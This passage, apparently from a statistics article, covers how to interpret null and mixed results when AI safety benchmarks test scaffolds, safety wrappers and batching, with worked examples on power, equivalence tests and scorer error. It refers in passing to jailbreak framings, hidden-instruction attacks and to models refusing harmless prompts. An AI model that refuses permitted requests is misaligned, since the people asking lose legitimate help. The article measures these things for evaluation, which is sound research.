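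Critics reply that equal weights are often accidental. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench abilities correlate at 0.89, so an average that includes both counts nearly the same behaviour twice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting separate abilities where benchmarks diverge, justifying the weights, and checking whether a new benchmark adds anything. Gringras proposes a scorecard with no composite score, listing the safety rate for each benchmark under each deployment setup, along with the number needed to harm and a record of how the evaluators ran the study.

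One way to make the decision from the table is to set a minimum for each task, for example that the lower end of its 90% interval must lie above −2 pp. All three scaffolds fail this rule. ReAct fails on XSTest/OR-Bench, the multi-agent scaffold on BBQ, and map-reduce on BBQ and TruthfulQA. If the same rule applied only to the pooled effect, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold would pass.

Requiring a minimum result on every task also has drawbacks. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tasks, it has only a 41% chance of passing them all. To raise that to 80%, each task needs enough items to give the change about a 95% chance of passing it. The rule also lets a modest loss on one task block a change that brings large gains on others, which may be the wrong decision if the failing task matters little to the system's users.

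We think minimums are the better default for safety, because a gain in truthfulness doesn't compensate the people affected by a biased answer. An average is still useful for choosing among the options that pass. For example, a developer with ten candidate scaffolds could reject any that fail a minimum, then rank the rest by a weighted average. The weights would be set in advance, based on how often users encounter each kind of problem and how much harm it does.

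## What it means when every task shows no effect

Sometimes an evaluator finds no effect on average or on any individual task. The change may be harmless, but a study that could not have detected harm would give the same results. The table lists five explanations and a check for each.

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The change has no effect on any task, or a negligible one | Run an equivalence test on every task |
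| The tasks have too few items | Look at the width of each interval and the number of flips |
| The scores are already at the floor or ceiling | Look at the baseline scores, and add harder items |
| The change never took effect | Use logs to count the responses for which it was active |
| The scorer is too coarse to register the change | Compare the raw responses, and rescore a sample by another method |

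A *positive control*, a change already known to move the score, helps with the last three. The evaluator runs it on the same items with the same scorer. If the score doesn't move, a null result for any other change on that task is weak evidence that it has no effect.

### How weak the evidence can be

Suppose four tasks show effects of +3, −3, +2 and −2 pp, each with a standard error of 2 pp. None of them is significant (p ≈ 0.13 for the larger two and 0.32 for the others). Cochran's Q, which tests whether the effects differ, is

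Q = (9 + 9 + 4 + 4)/4 = 6.5

on 3 degrees of freedom, below the 5% threshold of 7.8 (p ≈ 0.09). The average effect is zero with a standard error of 1 pp, so its 90% interval runs from −1.6 to +1.6 pp and passes an equivalence test at ±2 pp.

Tasks could still have opposing effects when the average is equivalent to zero, no task shows a significant effect, and the effects do not differ significantly. All three are true here, but the 90% interval for the second task runs from −6.3 to +0.3 pp, and the estimated between-task standard deviation τ is 2.2 pp. If the true effects were +3, −3, +2 and −2 pp, a study of this size would get a significant Q only about 55% of the time (our calculation).

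The opposite error is to overlook a small effect that every task shares. Suppose all four effects are −1.5 pp with standard errors of 1 pp. None is significant on its own (p ≈ 0.13), but their average is −1.5 pp with a standard error of 0.5 pp, which is clearly significant (p ≈ 0.003).

The two examples are extreme cases of a single identity. If z is an effect divided by its standard error, then for independent tasks

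Σ zₖ² = z² of the precision-weighted average + Q

The first term on the right measures a shift common to all tasks, and the second measures differences between them. The two terms are 0 and 6.5 in the example with opposing effects, and 9 and 0 in the one with a shared fall. A claim that no task shows an effect therefore needs both tests, because neither detects what the other does.

Real evaluations run into the same problem. Khan and colleagues revised their safety wrapper automatically, using the failures of one model, and then tried it on another, GPT-5.3-Codex, with 150 prompts from six benchmarks. Compared with the model alone, 10 responses got worse and 4 got better, which is a null result (p = 0.18). We worked out the number of unsafe responses in each group from the published rates:

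| Type of attack | Model alone | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (three benchmarks) | 1 of 75 | 8 of 75 |
| Harmful tasks for an agent | 2 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Instructions hidden in a document | 6 of 25 | 4 of 25 |

Only one response to a harmful request was unsafe to begin with, so at most one can have improved. Either seven responses must have become unsafe and none safe (p = 0.016), or eight must have become unsafe and one safe (p = 0.039). The improvement on hidden instructions helped hide this harm in the overall test. We chose the group after seeing the results, so these p-values are too low. On new prompts, the same version of the wrapper again had a higher unsafe rate than the model alone (7.1% against 4.5% over all attacks), though that difference was not significant either.

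### Why an interaction takes more data

Most studies choose their sample size to detect an average effect. The same sample is usually too small to detect a difference between tasks. Let s be the standard error of the average effect over two tasks with equal numbers of items. Each task effect uses half the data, so its standard error is √2 × s. The difference between the two effects then has a standard error of

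√(2s² + 2s²) = 2s

which is twice that of the average. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference as large as the average takes four times as many items. Detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many.

For the table, we assumed a study of two tasks with an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 4 percentage points. We calculated the chance that the study would detect the difference between the tasks.

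| True effects (pp) | Average (pp) | Difference (pp) | Chance of detecting the difference | Items needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and −6 | −4 | 4 | 29% | 4 times as many |
| −3 and −5 | −4 | 2 | 11% | 16 times as many |
| +4 and −4 | 0 | 8 | 80% | the same number |

In the last row, effects of +4 and −4 pp cancel in the average but lie 8 pp apart, so the interaction test is as likely to detect that difference as the test of the average is to detect a uniform fall of 4 pp. A non-significant interaction is therefore reasonable evidence against a large, symmetrical reversal, but very weak evidence that two losses are the same size.

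If only one of four tasks has changed, testing each task separately works best. To detect a fall of 4 percentage points on that task, the Q test needs about 30% more items than separate tests with a Bonferroni correction, and a test of the average needs 2.8 times as many as the separate tests (our calculation). Evaluators don't know the pattern of effects in advance, so it makes sense to plan for all three tests.

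Gringras calculated that 500 items per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 5.8 percentage points for one model on one benchmark, starting from 90% safe responses. Using the same method, we calculate that the effects on two such benchmarks would have to differ by about 8.2 percentage points for the same chance of detecting the difference. Both figures treat the responses as independent, and pairing the responses makes smaller effects detectable.

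More responses don't help much if they all come from the same few items. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The factual-recall questions, which have no safety content, showed a difference of only −1.0 pp. The 100 responses in each format came from five models answering just ten questions in two setups. Resampling the questions gave a 95% interval from −16 to +15 pp, and Gringras does not claim equivalence. Treating the responses as independent would have given a narrower interval, about 12 pp either side of the estimate (our calculation).

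### Scores with no room to move

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused all 75 harmful requests in Khan and colleagues' first test before they added any wrapper. No wrapper could have improved that score, so a null result there can't show whether a wrapper helps. It can still give some evidence about whether a wrapper does harm, because the score could have fallen.

The usual standard-error formula fails in this situation. With no unsafe responses under either condition, it gives a standard error of zero and an interval of zero width, which would pass any equivalence test. An exact method avoids this. If a model gives no unsafe responses to n items, the 95% upper limit for its true unsafe rate is

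1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or about 3.9% for 75 items and 11% for 25. A benchmark with 25 items and no failures cannot rule out an unsafe rate of one in ten.

A different format or harder questions can leave more room for improvement. In the format experiment, the five models scored between 97.5% and 100% on open-ended BBQ questions, so no scaffold could have raised any of them by more than 2.5 pp. In multiple-choice form, they scored between 90.0% and 96.7% on the same questions. The two formats used different scoring methods, so the lower scores do not necessarily mean that the models were more biased.

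Paired data can run out of flips in the same way. The two-sided exact version of McNemar's test treats each flip as the toss of a fair coin. If all m flips go in one direction, which is the strongest result possible, then

p = 2 × 0.5ᵐ

The smallest p-value the test can produce is 0.0625 with five flips and 0.031 with six. Reaching p < 0.05 therefore takes at least six flips, or at least eight with a Bonferroni correction for four tasks.

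When Khan and colleagues added the revised wrapper to Haiku, 3 items improved and 2 got worse (p = 1.0). When they switched from the original wrapper to the revised one, 2 improved and none got worse (p = 0.5). So few items changed that neither test could have detected an effect, even if all the changes had gone in the same direction.

Readers have to judge the number of flips against the number of items. Five flips among 150 independent items give a 95% upper limit of about 7% on the flip rate, while five among 5,000 give an upper limit of about 0.2%. The net change can't be larger than the flip rate, so the second result is strong evidence that the condition has almost no effect on the task. Both results could have a p-value of 1.0, so a report should also give the interval.

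### Changes that never took effect

A condition can be set in an experiment's configuration file without affecting the responses. Gringras tried a scaffold called the Recursive Language Model, in which the model processes a long input by calling itself on parts of it. The benchmark's restrictive system prompt stopped the scaffold from working in all ten cases tested with GPT-5.2. Scoring those responses as "scaffolded" could have produced a null result on every benchmark without testing the scaffold.

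In one comparison, Khan and colleagues tested a condition that only marks untrusted text as data. For prompts without untrusted text, the model received the same input as in the baseline, and the system reused the stored responses. The effect on harmful-request benchmarks was therefore zero by design, and only the benchmark with hidden instructions tested the method.

More often, a change is active for some of the responses. If it has no effect on the others, then

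average effect = share of responses affected × effect on those responses

The keyword rules in the wrapper flagged 38.7% of attacks, but only 0.4% after simple obfuscation. If the extra guidance that these rules trigger made flagged prompts 5 pp safer, the overall score would improve by 1.9 pp on plain attacks and by 0.02 pp on obfuscated ones. A null result on obfuscated attacks would therefore not be evidence about whether the guidance works, because the rules almost never triggered it.

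ReAct has a milder version of this problem, because only about a quarter of the logged responses include a tool call. If ReAct affected only those responses, an average effect of −2 pp would mean a fall of about 8 pp among them (our calculation). ReAct also changes the instructions for every response, so 8 pp is an upper estimate. Anyone deploying ReAct for work that needs many tool calls should still be cautious about relying on its three near-zero task effects.

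Evaluators can tell whether the change was active for each response by logging what the model received and which parts of the system ran. It is safer to report the effect over all items, along with the share of responses for which the change was active, than to drop the inactive responses from the main analysis. A scaffold may call tools mainly on difficult items, so dropping the other responses could skew the results toward those items.

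### Scorers that miss the change

Scoring errors shrink a real effect. Let a be the share of truly safe responses that the scorer marks as safe, and b the share of truly unsafe ones that it marks as unsafe. If these shares are the same under both conditions,

measured effect = (a + b − 1) × true effect

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, a true fall of 5 pp appears as 3 pp. An equivalence test that passes at ±2 pp then shows only that the true effect is within about ±3.3 pp. If the scorer makes different errors under the two conditions, it can also create an apparent effect or cancel a real one.

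In their early tests, Khan and colleagues used a text-matching rule to detect refusals of harmless prompts. The rule detected no refusals from GPT-5.3-Codex, with or without the first version of the wrapper. But it checked only the opening of each response and missed refusals phrased as a redirection. Its agreement with a language-model judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.22 in the first test and 0.05 in the second. They then switched to the judge for every harmless prompt. In a test on new prompts, the model refused 13.3% on its own and 5.3% with a later version of the wrapper. Because the prompts also changed, the new scorer may not explain the whole difference from the earlier results, but the earlier zeros were clearly weak evidence.

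When very different systems all give the same result, the test may be faulty. In a side experiment with three commercial and open-source agent frameworks, Gringras found that four models never chose "unknown" on BBQ. The program that loaded the questions had left out the answer options, so no model could have chosen it. Any comparison of "unknown" rates between the frameworks would have shown no difference. Gringras found the error by reading the prompts and responses.

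A positive control would also have revealed it. In the main scaffolding study, map-reduce can serve as one, because it moved the average score by more than 6 pp on every task except sycophancy, where it still moved Opus and Llama 4 far in opposite directions. ReAct's near-zero effects are therefore less likely to come from scores that cannot move.

Map-reduce is a crude control, though. A scorer that detects a 19 pp fall could still miss a 3 pp one, and losing answer options differs in kind from a subtle shift in caution. The best control acts on the behaviour under study and has an effect only slightly larger than the equivalence margin. For over-refusal, this could be a system prompt that tells the model to be careful. To test the scorer alone, an evaluator can replace 3% of safe responses with unsafe ones and check that the measured score falls by about 3 pp.

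### The batching study

Servers often process several users' requests together, in a *batch*, to save time. This sometimes changes the answers, even at temperature zero. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the last digits of a sum, and the size of a batch can change that order. Occasionally this changes the model's choice of one word, and the rest of the response then differs too.

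*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether batching also changes refusals. Of its six groups of tasks, three count as safety tasks: harmful requests from AdvBench, jailbreak prompts, and BBQ. The other three are controls for general capability: MMLU (knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science reasoning), and TruthfulQA, which the scaffolding study counts as a safety benchmark. None of the groups measures over-refusal, so a model that became more cautious in batches would look safer even if it also refused more harmless requests.

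The first experiment compared different batch sizes on three small models. Safety labels flipped in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. Kadadekar read 63 of the candidate flips, judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, and attributed the rest to scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. This lowers the estimated flip rate to about 0.16%. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 3,750 comparisons to expect six flips (our calculation). A second experiment, with 15 models, found almost equal flip rates for safety and capability tasks (a ratio of 0.94).

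The third experiment tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch. Across 14,250 records and five conditions, it found no aggregate effect, with a minimum detectable effect of 4.7 pp. That figure is not an upper limit on the true effect, because a study with the usual 80% chance of detection would miss a true effect of 4.7 pp one time in five. Under the same assumption, the standard error is about 1.7 pp, so even an estimate of exactly zero would have a 90% interval of about ±2.8 pp, too wide to pass an equivalence test at ±2 pp (our calculation).

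Requests were confirmed to have run together in only 22.1% of cases. In the worst case, where none of the other requests shared a batch, an average effect of 4.7 pp would correspond to about 21 pp on the requests that did (our calculation). The true figure is probably smaller, because requests in many of the unconfirmed cases may also have run together. Kadadekar notes that the low rate of confirmation biases the result towards showing no effect.

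Few responses flipped, but 28 of the 31 flips across three conditions were towards unsafe responses (90%, 95% interval 75% to 97%). Kadadekar lists McNemar's test among the analyses that found no effect, which is hard to reconcile with these counts, because an exact McNemar test of 28 flips against 3 gives p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ (our calculation). The aggregate tests may have used different labels or comparisons. The flips may also come from fewer than 31 prompts, because one unusual baseline response could produce a flip in all three conditions.

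Both findings could still be broadly right. A net change of 25 responses would equal 4.7 percentage points only if the three conditions had about 530 comparisons in total. With many more comparisons, it would be a small but real loss of safety. Kadadekar similarly treats the direction as worth monitoring but too uncertain to justify changing how servers group requests.

The direction also differs between experiments:

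| Experiment | Flips towards unsafe | Flips towards safe |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, three models | 26 | 18 |
| Batch size, fifteen models | 81 | 159 |
| Other requests in the batch | 28 | 3 |

Adding the three rows together would give a small majority of safe flips and hide the imbalance in the last row. The table does not establish a reversal, because the experiments used different models and scoring methods, and some flips in the first row may be scoring errors.

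Kadadekar reports neither the effect of sharing a batch on each task nor a test of whether that effect differs between tasks. A loss on jailbreak prompts could therefore have offset a gain on BBQ. The ratio of safety to capability flips does not show whether this happened, because it combines three safety tasks and ignores the direction of the flips.

One of the study's equivalence comparisons had almost no chance of failing. Kadadekar grouped the 15 models by how their developers had trained them to be safe, and the groups' average flip rates differed by only 0.28 pp, inside the margin of ±3 pp. But the individual models' flip rates ranged from 0.00% to 2.39%, so the group averages would have differed by less than 3 pp however the models were grouped. Kadadekar does not claim equivalence, because there are only 15 models. Such a claim would also need a margin that is small compared with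 how much the scores could plausibly vary.

The strongest null result in the study comes from a fourth experiment, in which Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had flipped earlier. With the standard server software, 22 labels flipped again. This run served as a positive control, showing that these items and this scorer could detect the effect. With a setting that keeps the arithmetic the same whatever the batch size, no label flipped and no text changed. If two responses are identical, the effect is exactly zero on any task and with any consistent scorer. This is better evidence than a non-significant test, although it covers only these selected cases, three small models and one kind of hardware.

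### Why several nulls may count as one

Four null results are more convincing than one if they are independent. Suppose a change harms four tasks, and each test has a 50% chance of detecting the harm. The chance that all four tests miss it is 6% if they are independent. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 50%, the same as for a single test.

Tests that share items can depend on each other. In a later test, Khan and colleagues had only eight unused requests left from JailbreakBench, so they wrapped each in five jailbreak framings to get 40 prompts. If a model firmly refuses one request in every framing, the five null results are mostly one result repeated. Correlated changes carry less information, as they do when several models answer the same item. If the correlation between framings of the same request were 0.5, the variance of the average would be three times as large as for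 independent prompts, so the 40 prompts would count as about 13.

Tasks that measure the same trait can also share a true effect, even if they have no items in common. Null results on several refusal benchmarks strengthen the evidence about refusal, because each benchmark adds new items, but they add little evidence about bias or truthfulness. Five null results on refusal benchmarks and one on a bias benchmark therefore cover about two kinds of behaviour, and the evidence about bias is weak.

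The hardest dependence between task results to notice is a fault in the whole experiment. If the change never took effect, every task shows a null result, and adding more benchmarks would not reveal the fault. Suppose 10% of experiments have such a fault, and half of the working ones would show an effect on at least one task. Then 18% of uniform nulls come from faulty experiments (our calculation). Checking the logs would reveal the fault.

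### Evidence for no effect on any task

The claim that a change affects no task requires a passing equivalence test on every task. These tests don't need a correction for multiple testing, because if the claim is false, at least one true effect lies outside the equivalence margin, and the test on that task has at most a 5% chance of passing by mistake.

Claiming that every task shows no effect requires a large number of items. With a flip rate of 10% and no true effect, one task needs about 2,100 items for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of ±2 pp. For an 80% chance that four independent tasks all pass, each needs about 3,200. A margin of ±5 pp reduces this to about 510 items per task (our calculations), which several existing benchmarks can supply. The wider margin is acceptable if the evaluator chooses it in advance and would be willing to deploy a system that was 5 pp less safe on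 any one task.

In the scaffolding study, only 4 of the 12 task effects passed the equivalence test at ±2 pp. Six of the other eight were too large to pass, with intervals wholly outside the margin, two of them on the side of improvement. The remaining two both concern sycophancy. The multi-agent gain is significant, but it is unclear from the data whether it exceeds 2 pp. Map-reduce showed no significant effect, but it narrowly failed the equivalence test because its 90% interval ends at +2.07 pp.

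The number of passes depends on the margin. Gringras also names margins of 1, 3 and 5 pp as sensitivity checks. From the published intervals, we count one pass at 1 pp, five at 3 pp and six at 5 pp.

Passing on every task supports a claim about those tasks only. To say anything about similar tasks outside the study, an evaluator also needs an upper bound on τ, because a non-significant Q does not show that τ is small. One way to find the bound is to try increasing values of τ in

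Q(τ) = Σ (dₖ − d̄)² ÷ (SEₖ² + τ²)

where d̄ is the average weighted by 1/(SEₖ² + τ²). The 95% upper bound is the value of τ at which Q(τ) falls to the 5th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For four tasks, that percentile is 0.35. Any larger τ would make effects as similar as the observed ones too unlikely.

The bound is loose when there are few tasks. We calculated both columns of the table by assuming that the effects vary exactly as much as sampling error predicts and that every task has the same standard error.

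| Number of tasks | 95% upper bound on τ | Bound if each standard error is 0.6 pp |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 standard errors | 1.6 pp |
| 10 | 1.3 standard errors | 0.8 pp |
| 20 | 0.9 standard errors | 0.6 pp |

If the average effect is zero and the true effects are normally distributed, τ (their standard deviation across tasks) must be below about 1 percentage point (pp) for 95% of tasks to lie within ±2 pp. Showing this with four tasks requires a standard error of about 0.36 pp for each task, which takes roughly 7,500 items per task at a flip rate of 10%. Spreading the same total number of items over ten tasks gives a tighter bound on τ but makes each task's equivalence test harder to pass.

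ReAct shows why the claim should not extend beyond the data. For its three near-zero task effects, the upper bound on τ is about 1.8 pp, which would put the effects on most similar tasks between roughly −3.4 and +3.8 pp (our calculation). But the score on XSTest/OR-Bench fell by 5.24 pp. An evaluator who had run only the other three benchmarks could have correctly reported no effect larger than 2 pp on any of them, and would have missed this drop.

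A report of a uniform null should therefore name the tasks, the margin and the checks. With invented figures for four tasks, it could read:

> The change had no effect larger than 2 pp on any of the four benchmarks we tested. Every 90% interval lay within ±2 pp, and the average effect was 0.0 pp (90% interval −0.5 to +0.5). Q was 3.1 on 3 degrees of freedom (p = 0.38), and the 95% upper bound on τ was 1.7 pp. The change was active for 99% of responses, and a positive control lowered each score by 3 to 5 pp.

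If the equivalence tests fail, the report should give the largest loss consistent with the data. For the four effects of +3, −3, +2 and −2 pp, it could read, "We found no significant effect on any of the four benchmarks, but we cannot rule out a fall of about 6 pp on one of them."
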